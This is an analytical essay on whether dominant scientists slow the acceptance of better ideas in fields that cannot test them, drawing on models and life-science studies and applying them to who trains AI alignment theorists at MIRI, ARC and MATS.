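Their examples from science suggest two reasons why power can be low. The first is that sometimes the tests don't exist. Copernicus published his model of the solar system in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century, until Galileo's telescopes revealed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter.

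In other cases tests exist, but careers don't depend on the results. In the 1830s, the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that death was 76% more common among pneumonia patients bled in the first four days than among those bled later. The 1942 edition of a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients. Radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, also outlasted evidence against it. In 1961 George Crile compared matched patients and found that those who had the operation lived no longer than those who had less drastic surgery. It still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968, and a large randomized trial confirmed Crile's finding only in 1981. Trainees had qualified as surgeons by showing that they could perform the operation, whatever its results.

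Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. Even unbiased astronomers might have rejected Copernicus before the telescope, because they had no good reason to switch. The medical cases support the model better because doctors had evidence available, though their distrust of statistics could explain the delay in accepting it without any bias in promotion.

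The model also leaves out two ways real fields change. Its scientists never change their minds, whereas many geologists came to accept plate tectonics. It also has no outsiders, whereas in real fields outsiders wrote most of the additional papers after star scientists died. Either kind of change could save the better paradigm. But scientists usually need evidence to change their minds, and outsiders must get past the same evaluators. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the worse paradigm can still prevail when committees decide on tenure, or when supporters of the better paradigm train more students.

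### Keeping rival ideas alive

A field can also abandon a good idea without any bias, if everyone learns of the same discouraging results at once. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment is well understood, so only work on the new one can show which is better. The researchers put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising to them, so the last two try the new one.

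Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Anyone who hears both should multiply the odds in the new treatment's favour by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. The most optimistic researcher's odds fall from 0.66/0.34 = 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, and since working on it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had not heard about the other experiment, their probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and work on the new treatment would have continued.

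Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements. In the ring, researchers saw only their two neighbours' results. In the fully connected group, they saw everyone's results. The wheel was a ring plus one researcher connected to all the others, much like a dominant scientist whose work the whole field follows. The ring found the better method most often but took longest. The fully connected group was the fastest and least reliable, and the wheel came in between.

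When Zollman examined every possible network of six people, the total number of connections predicted failure, but inequality in connections did not. A field in which everyone follows one person's results may therefore do no worse than one in which everyone follows everyone's. But the model covers only part of what a leader does, because its central researcher reports results honestly and has no power over what others study.

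*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that sparse communication helps only on difficult problems. In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With a gap that small, 1,000 trials of the better method will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If the better method's success rate is 53%, this happens only about 3% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, at that rate, the sparse ring network had no advantage in a group of six.

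The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.1% of simulations, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it but needed 1,977 rounds, and few fields would wait about a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate below 1%.

Sparse communication does help when there are few researchers, little data and theories that are hard to tell apart. These conditions are fairly typical of a field that can barely test its ideas. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues advise against reducing communication. More researchers or more data would improve accuracy with fewer drawbacks, and researchers who can't get more data have the most need of each other's results. They also point out that connected groups do better in similar models where some members are trying to sway the field instead of looking for the truth.

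Across these models, a field benefits from disagreement that lasts a while and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving a team's solutions work by keeping its members' ideas varied while they move towards agreement. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that limiting information sometimes helped groups in laboratory experiments too, although participants in those experiments could score their answers to the puzzles. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

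Stubborn scientists can be useful here because strong initial opinions help keep rival ideas alive, according to Zollman's review. Several stubborn leaders with different ideas might therefore serve a field well, but a single stubborn leader with many followers would reduce the variety of ideas.

### When replacing scientists helps

Planck expected new ideas to win as their opponents died. In simulations, Martins (2009, *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*) found that whether this happens depends on how much weight scientists give to experiments.

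In the model, 1,024 scientists sit on a grid, each with four neighbours, and choose between a true theory and a false one. Whenever scientists see a neighbour's choice, their own opinion moves one step towards it, so those surrounded by agreement become increasingly hard to convert. Some scientists also do experiments, which always favour the true theory. At each step, these experimenters consult their own results with probability r and a neighbour otherwise.

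When no scientists died, groups of neighbours could keep one another loyal to the false theory indefinitely. Martins then let scientists die at random and replaced them with newcomers who held mild opinions. The chance that a newcomer favoured the true theory equalled the share of scientists who currently supported it. The true theory could then spread from as few as 1% of scientists to the whole field, but only if r was above about one third.

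The reason for this figure is easiest to see from an experimenter with one neighbour who supports the true theory and three who don't. The average push towards the true theory at each step is

r + (1 − r) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3r − 1)/2

If r is 0.5, the push is +0.25 and the experimenter gradually comes to accept the true theory. If r is 0.2, the push is −0.2, so the neighbours prevail even though every experiment favours the true theory. In that case the deaths did not help, and in several simulations the few original supporters of the true theory abandoned it.

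Martins also ran the model without experiments. The result then depended on where newcomers got their opinions. When newcomers leaned towards the majority, a high death rate could produce complete agreement without any evidence. When they were equally likely to favour either theory, the field never agreed, and most opinions became moderate if the death rate was high enough.

The threshold of one third is specific to this grid and assumes that experiments are never wrong, so it is weak evidence about real fields. The comparison between newcomers is more useful. If the people who replace a leader were trained in the field and have absorbed its majority view, the leader's death may do little more than make an untestable field more unanimous.

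### Closed communities that collapse

Biomedicine provides some evidence on what happens to ideas that stay within a small circle. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang and colleagues followed the 28,504 subfields from the study of star scientists' deaths. They measured how far each subfield's papers were from the papers that cited them, both by who works with whom and by keywords. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell over two years by an extreme amount relative to its own history. About 16% of the subfields (4,480) collapsed.

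Ideas cited mainly by people close to the original authors were more likely to collapse. The odds of collapse were 74% higher (range 44% to 111%) when social distance was one standard deviation below the average than when it was one above. For distance measured by keywords, they were about 50% higher. Collapse was also more common where stars had written more of the papers and where their collaborators held more of the grant money. The odds of collapse were about 13% lower in subfields that had lost a star than in comparable ones that hadn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

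The main example is research on regenerating the heart with stem cells, led by Piero Anversa. A 2002 paper by his group was cited many times within five years, mostly by nearby researchers. Anversa reviewed hundreds of papers for one of the area's main journals, more than anyone else in that period, and had influence over grants. But other laboratories could not reproduce the early findings, and by 2018 journals had retracted more than 30 papers amid allegations of fabricated data. By contrast, a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy by Tasuku Honjo's group gained attention slowly but spread to distant laboratories, and the work contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2018.

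A collapse in citations does not prove that the ideas were wrong. Researchers may leave a subfield because they have solved its main problem, and correct work on a narrow subject may interest few outsiders. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that small, close-knit groups may be needed to start risky projects, which agrees with the case for protecting young fields.

The collapse of the heart research was in a sense a success, because it happened after outsiders had repeated the experiments. In a field where nobody can do that, a mistaken idea might keep its following much longer. Even where tests exist, funders can be slow to move their money elsewhere. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, typically about six per subfield by 2019.

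### Agreement without independent checks

A closed community can also become too confident. Duede and Evans argue that as scientists share more methods, data and collaborators, they confirm one another's findings more often, but each confirmation is weaker evidence.

Suppose a laboratory confirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Each independent confirmation then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, so five of them raise even odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if all five laboratories use the same contaminated cells and so always get the same result, the last four confirmations add nothing. The odds are then only 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that the claim is false, though the researchers may feel just as sure as if their results were independent.

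This argument doesn't require a dominant leader, though a leader who trained the heads of all five laboratories would make shared errors more likely. Duede and Evans present no new data, but they cite Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), who found that centralized scientific communities were less likely to produce replicable results. Duede and Evans overstate the evidence when they write that innovation after a star's death emerges only where the star's former students don't control journals and grant panels. The study of star deaths examined collaborators in general, not just former students, and its evidence on their influence was weak.

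Duede and Evans's example from the history of artificial intelligence is also less one-sided than it first appears. Early programs that followed explicit logical rules did well at chess and proving theorems, and for decades this success drew money and interest away from neural networks. The rules later failed on less orderly problems. But as they acknowledge, early computers were too slow and data too scarce for neural networks to work well. Researchers who concentrated on rules may have been making the best use of the machines they had.

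### When members can only compare opinions

A field without experiments may have other tests. A mathematician can find a gap in a proof, and a philosopher can find a case that a theory gets wrong. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, such checks count as power if they affect who gets a job. A field of theorists could therefore have more power than a branch of medicine that ignores the results of its trials.

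Where even these checks are missing, members have no results to share and can only compare opinions. Zollman describes a common model of this, in which people repeatedly average their own estimate with those of everyone they listen to. They end up agreeing, and the best-connected people influence the consensus most. Laboratory experiments have confirmed that well-connected people pull a group's estimate towards their own first guess.

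The model can be used to estimate roughly how good a leader would have to be to help the field. Suppose a field has ten members. The leader listens to everyone, and the other nine listen only to themselves and the leader. If each member gives equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own, the leader's first guess counts for 36% of the final consensus and each follower's for 7%. If everyone listened to everyone, each guess would count for 10%.

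If the ten guesses are independent and equally accurate, equal weights are best, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Following the leader gives a more accurate consensus only if the leader's typical error is less than about 61% of everyone else's. Some leaders may well be that much better than their colleagues, but a field without tests can't compare their errors. It will have to judge researchers by reputation, which may depend on how many people already agree with them.

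The calculation also assumes that the followers made their first guesses independently. If the leader trained all nine, they may share the leader's errors, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Encouraging them to listen to one another would then make little difference, and the field would need opinions from people who trained elsewhere.

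## How far the evidence applies to AI alignment theory

A field that can't test its ideas needs some members who didn't learn them from its leaders. Whether alignment theory has enough such members depends on who trained its theorists. The senior figures most likely to have trained many of them worked at two organizations. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sponsored work on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano leads an attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their outputs.

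### Who trained the theorists

Nobody appears to have compiled a genealogy of alignment theorists. The academic databases would miss many of them, because people often enter AI safety without a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed people who had been through a leading training programme and found that only 20% of respondents had a PhD.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of how concentrated the field was. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organizations that work on technical AI safety, which together have about 620 full-time-equivalent staff. Five of them specialize in agent foundations or other theory. MIRI had about 10 theory staff until 2024, ARC has 4, and three smaller groups (Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal) have 8 between them. MIRI and ARC together employed 14 of these 22, or 64%. Without MIRI's team, the total falls to 12, about 2% of all technical staff, and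 ARC employs a third of those 12.

This only loosely supports the claim about a few senior figures for the years before 2024. An organization that employs a researcher may not have trained them, and a list of organizations leaves out people who work alone or in ordinary university departments. In the alumni survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently. Most of the university groups on the list study language models, reinforcement learning or interpretability (the inner workings of neural networks), so they probably train few theorists.

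Even the number of theorists is uncertain. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* divides theory into nine research agendas. Its staffing estimates for eight of them add up to between 14 and 73 people, and some people work on more than one agenda.

The clearest record of current mentoring comes from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley that pairs new researchers with mentors for ten weeks. For autumn 2026, MATS described eight theory streams, two of which came from the older traditions. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, ran one on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and ARC ran the other from its own offices. The remaining six covered subjects such as statistical physics models of learning, mathematical proofs that an AI system's output is correct, and the moral status of AI. But MATS did not say how many fellows each stream had, and some of the other mentors may have learned from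 MIRI or ARC earlier.

Mentoring across the whole programme is also now shared among more people. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, or about three scholars for each mentor. By 2026, it placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. These figures cover every track, and theory may have changed less than the rest.

### What a mentor can pass on in ten weeks

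Each week, Demski's fellows by default have a one-hour individual meeting with him and a two-hour group meeting, or 30 hours over the programme. A doctoral student who met an adviser for one hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would spend 225 hours with them over five years. If influence depended only on time spent together, MATS mentors would have much less influence than doctoral advisers.

A mentor can quickly shape which problems a newcomer finds interesting. Demski aims to settle each fellow's topic by the second week, after explaining the current state of his own research. He says that a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. A fellow who learns this from a mentor learns part of a framing as well as some technique. ARC chooses projects based on both its own research goals and the fellow's preferences. Some fellows there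 work with several mentors, but all of those mentors belong to ARC.

Some mentors now pass on ideas that an earlier leader developed. Another MATS stream, based in London, offers projects on estimating quantities without random sampling and on what counts as an explanation of a mathematical fact, both of which are ARC's own topics.

MIRI's history, however, shows that junior theorists can depart from their leaders' version of a problem. Scott Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about, as their own take on agent foundations. MIRI says its researchers followed the paths they saw fit, even though its research leaders found none promising enough to concentrate on. This looks more like tolerance than control, though all these researchers worked at an institute Yudkowsky and Soares led.

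### What happened when leaders left theory

Leaders have left alignment theory, but their reasons for leaving make these departures poor natural experiments. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI continued to support that work and agent foundations on a smaller scale. MIRI (2024) announced it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team. MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

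Yudkowsky and Soares gave up in mid-career on research programmes they had sponsored, which Planck's stubborn opponents would not have done. But they objected that the work would take too long, so their departure is not evidence that they had come to doubt its assumptions. It also differs from the death of a star scientist in the life sciences because the team lost its salaries as well as its sponsors.

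Former colleagues suffered a setback, as collaborators do when a star scientist dies. In August 2024 Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. MIRI's decision and his search for money had taken up much of his research time that year. By autumn 2026 he was mentoring at MATS, so the closure interrupted his work on agent foundations but did not end it.

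Other people also kept working on the subject. Dovetail's founder, Alex Altair, said in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that the group averaged about two full-time staff during 2024. The 2025 staff count lists five. The two figures come from different people, and a couple of grants can double a group this small. The 2025 review lists 14 pieces of work on agent foundations and one closely related agenda in the year that began five months after MIRI's team left.

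Nobody can tell from these numbers whether outsiders came in after the leaders left. Suppose theorists produce 65 papers and posts a year, the total in the 2025 review, and a leader's departure raises that output by the same percentage as a star's death raised non-collaborators' output in the life sciences, a little over 8%. That would add between five and six pieces a year. If papers arrive at random, the total would vary by about eight (√65) from year to year anyway. Detecting the effect would take many such departures, and alignment theory has had two or three.

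Christiano's absence from ARC is the other main case. By June 2024 he headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he returned to lead ARC in 2026. While he was away, ARC continued with his general approach, and one of its researchers wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. This fits the view that colleagues continue a leader's work, but it is weak evidence because it rests on one insider's impression and Christiano co-wrote some of ARC's research during those years. ARC has not hidden criticism either, since it publicized a series of posts by a former employee, David Matolcsi, that examines obstacles to its plans.

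### Refine's search for new approaches

In 2022 the London company Conjecture tried to produce theorists who did not follow the existing leaders. Its programme, Refine, looked for people with unusual ways of thinking who might develop "radically different agendas". Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that newcomers who start alone struggle to get feedback, because most of it comes from researchers they don't yet know.

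Refine missed its target of producing radically different research agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants had produced one a few weeks after the programme ended. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which stayed fairly close to established approaches, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help build the field, and the fifth wanted more training first. The participants also wrote about 25 posts and said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Conjecture did not plan another cohort.

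The organizer mostly blamed recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist that way. He added that PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruited a more varied group, also had trouble finding social scientists.

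This is useful evidence about where the field finds its people, and it does not require any leader to have turned anyone away. However, Refine was far too small to test whether new approaches are possible. If each participant had a chance p of success, the probability of five failures is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% for any p up to 0.45. The results are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost half. They are also what one would expect if success were rare, because if one newcomer in 20 develops a radically different agenda, a group of five will contain no such person 77% of the time.

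The assessment also came very early, in November 2022. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose posts appear on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page, later worked on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network as it learns. That approach now has its own organization, Timaeus, with about eight staff. Refine may have had little to do with this, but the count was taken too early to include it.

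### Entry while the founders were active

New groups formed while the founders were still in the field. CORAL began in 2017, Dovetail in 2022 and Orthogonal in 2023, while MIRI still had its Agent Foundations team. Timaeus also opened in 2023. MATS says that strong candidates for its theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory.

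Some entrants also questioned how the field posed its problem. Much work on agent foundations starts from a single agent with goals. The mentor of one MATS stream argues that existing frameworks poorly describe agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. The 2025 review now has a category for work that puts interactions among many agents first, with 62 entries, nearly as many as the 65 under theory. The contributors it names include the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, all of whom had established careers in other fields. In this they resemble the outsiders who entered subfields after a star scientist died, but they arrived while alignment theory's founders were still alive and well known.

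The counts are approximate. The reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from one of the organizations covered reported that three of its outputs appeared under invented titles. Much of the multi-agent work is also practical rather than theoretical. Even so, this much activity makes it unlikely that the founders kept rival framings out of alignment research altogether. They may still have slowed such work, since nobody knows how much there would have been without them.

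Public money offers newcomers another way to enter the field. The British government's research agency ARIA and its AI Security Institute are both among the funders of CORAL's research agenda. Judging how such funding affects entry would require knowing how many recipients were new to alignment and how many of those stayed.

### Alignment theory beside the life sciences

Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields that are organized differently. This warning applies to alignment theory, where research teams are often as small as those in pure mathematics. They also leave open whether the results hold for industrial research, where market signals guide the choice of approach. This matters because AI companies do much of the research closest to alignment theory.

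The table compares the two fields on seven features. The fourth column gives the likely effect of each difference on how much leaders can constrain alignment theory.

| Feature | American life sciences | Alignment theory | Leaders' influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of subfields | Perhaps a few dozen people | Greater | Weak |
| Funding | One dominant agency with many panels | A few philanthropic and public funders | Greater | Weak |
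| Network | Varies by subfield | Close-knit | Greater | Weak |
| Publishing | Journals with anonymous reviewers | Mostly public posts | Smaller | Moderate |
| Training | Several years | Often a few months | Unclear | Weak |
| Capital needs | Laboratories | Low, but rising | Smaller | Very weak |
| Tests | Experiments | Proofs and some numerical checks | Greater | Models only |

Alignment theory is so small that any prediction about it is uncertain. The subfields around a typical star together produced about 26 papers a year, so alignment theory publishes roughly as much as the subfields of two or three stars. An average over hundreds of stars is a poor guide to what will happen in such a small field. One or two people can also make up a large share of the field, and a single decision by MIRI's leaders removed almost half of the theorists on the staff list.

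Alignment theory has few funders, so a theorist rejected by one has few others to try. In the life sciences, outsiders seemed to enter fields less where a star's collaborators held more of the grant money, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it only slightly supports the worry about concentrated funding. Demski's months without a salary show the practical problem more directly.

Some evidence suggests that contacts help people get into the wider field of AI safety. MATS (2026) analysed about 2,200 applications for its summer programme, which led to about 120 offers. References from AI safety organizations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference. In earlier cohorts, these references were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, and other information about the applicants accounted for most of that link. Reviewers may therefore be giving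 them too much weight, which would favour people who already know someone in the field.

One of MATS's scoring formulas also favors applicants with familiar experience. For the empirical track, research skills make up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from their chosen streams. An applicant who scores 8 out of 10 on everything would keep a total of 8 with directly relevant experience but drop to 6.4 with distant experience. This may be a sensible way to find people who can be useful within ten weeks, and MATS does not say that it scores theorists this way. But a rule like this would exclude many of the outsiders who wrote the additional papers in the life sciences.

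Alignment theory looks most open in how work gets published. Theorists post much of their work online, so a hostile journal reviewer can't keep an idea from readers. Attention is harder to get, however. When Conjecture explained the purpose of Refine, it complained that the Alignment Forum, one of the main sites for such work, gave little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. An outsider can publish there, get no reply and give up without anyone having rejected the idea.

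It isn't clear whether short training strengthens or weakens a mentor's influence. Fellows spend less time with a mentor than doctoral students do and can change direction easily. But they may depend on the mentor more at the end, because they leave without a degree. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 named research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey had 123 respondents and probably overrepresents successful alumni, and MATS did not report theorists' answers separately.

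Many alignment theorists work alone or in very small groups and need little more than a computer and time to think. Azoulay and colleagues conjectured that fields change more easily when researchers can work alone and without scarce equipment. That would make change easier in alignment theory, but their comparison of subfields with and without large clinical trials gave the conjecture little support.

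The advantage may not last, either. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and that he wants to hire someone to secure access to models and computing power. If theorists come to need extensive access to both, whoever pays for it will gain influence over what theorists study.

### What alignment theorists can test

In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a slight bias towards one's own side can let a false paradigm survive where tests are weak. Alignment theory has some strong tests. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can check a proof for gaps, and ARC has made part of its work measurable. It tries to predict what a network will do on average by analysing the network's structure, then compares the prediction with the result of running the network on many random inputs. ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts online contests, have invited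 the public to improve on ARC's algorithms for networks with random weights.

Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that people can find such explanations for neural networks without far more effort than it took to train them, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

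This states the framing unusually clearly, which gives critics something definite to dispute. It also shows the limits of the tests, since a contest can establish that one algorithm estimates a network's behaviour better than another, but not that such estimates would make a powerful AI system safe. Christiano is convinced that they would greatly reduce the danger. He grants that this should not seem obvious to others, and he attributes his confidence to having thought about alignment for a very long time. A newcomer trying to decide whether he is right has little to go on except his judgement and that of people who disagree with him.

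At least some of those people are also prominent. ARC starts from the neural networks that companies already build, and Christiano argued as early as 2016 that advanced AI might well come from such methods. Agent foundations instead starts from agents in general. The two traditions disagree about which problem comes first, so a student could still find influential people on either side. Alignment theory is therefore more like a field with a few rival schools than one with a single dominant leader, and having rival schools tends to work better in models of scientific communities.

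### The case for the early leaders

Defenders of the early leaders can reply that without them there would have been little to constrain. Of the roughly 70 technical organizations in the 2025 staff count, only MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and DeepMind existed by the end of 2010. The number of technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in a comment on a fundraising post, wrote that many of the Agent Foundations team's ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

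The study of émigré chemists supports part of this reply, since it found that leading scientists can draw new people into a field. The direction of growth supports it too, because most newcomers would be doing agent foundations if the founders had attracted only disciples, but about 98% of the technical staff in the count do something else. Christiano even thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's, which he would have little need to say if he controlled the community.

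But rapid progress in AI would have brought many people to the subject anyway, so the founders can't take credit for all of the field's growth. The growth also doesn't show that they left its theory unconstrained. The people who first draw attention to a problem are also the first to describe it, and those who find the description unconvincing may never join the field, so surveys of the field miss them. A founder can therefore enlarge a field while narrowing its range of views, and the data on alignment theory can't show which effect was larger.

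### Measures and how to evaluate them

Programmes that train theorists could give each fellow a second mentor from another tradition. For example, one of Demski's fellows might also spend an hour a week with someone who works on statistical physics or proof systems. The main evidence for this is that life scientists with two dissimilar advisers were more likely to stay in research. This is only a correlation, and mathematicians with dissimilar supervisors were more likely to never train any students.

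A programme could test the idea by offering the second mentor to a randomly chosen half of its fellows. Suppose that 30% of fellows with one mentor go on to work outside that mentor's framing, and that a second mentor would raise this to 50%. The programme would need about 90 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take four and a half years if its theory track took 20 fellows twice a year. A graded measure, such as how many of the mentor's assumptions each fellow still relies on, could shorten this, since about 63 fellows per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

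Readers should judge the results without knowing which group each fellow was in. Mentors' ratings would be a poor substitute, because MATS finds that they mostly reflect a single overall impression. A mentor might also rate a fellow lower for no longer sharing the mentor's assumptions.

Funders could set aside grants for people entering from other fields. The best reason to do so comes from the life sciences, where outsiders wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers after entering a field. Funders could award some of these grants by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then compare winners and losers two or three years later. This need not lower quality much, because the exact order of borderline candidates is largely guesswork. In three MATS cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, though the true figure may be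 somewhat higher because only admitted applicants were rated. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026, which would be enough for a small lottery.

Refine's experience suggests that money alone would attract the usual applicants. A funder could take, say, 100 university departments in mathematics, linguistics and economics, advertise in 50 chosen at random, and compare the number of serious applications from those 50 with the number from the rest. This would be cheap and give results within a single round. Programmes that score applicants on relevant experience could also admit a few who would have qualified if experience had not been counted, and see how they do.

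Open contests like ARC's let people show what they can do without a reference. Organizers could evaluate these contests by recording how many of the best entrants had no earlier connection with AI safety and how many were still working on it a year later. However, a contest with a fixed scoring rule will attract better methods for solving the sponsor's problem rather than better ideas about which problems to solve. A prize for the most damaging criticism of an agenda's assumptions might do more to improve how problems are framed, if the judges came from outside the agenda.

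When an institute loses confidence in a line of research and closes it, a funder could pay the researchers for another year while they look for a new institution to host them. These grants would protect work from one leader's change of mind but would also prolong some projects that should end. Closures are too rare for a proper trial, so the funder could only follow each case and publish what happened.

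The evidence from the life sciences does not support forcing leaders to step down, and in alignment theory, forcing one out might also eliminate a large share of the field's jobs.

All of these evaluations would be easier if the field recorded who trained whom. Training programmes already know which mentor each fellow worked with, and with the fellows' consent they could publish those links and the fellows' earlier fields and later work. The list would be short enough for one person to maintain. Researchers could then check how many theorists trace their training back to the same few people, and whether the other theorists pose the problem differently.
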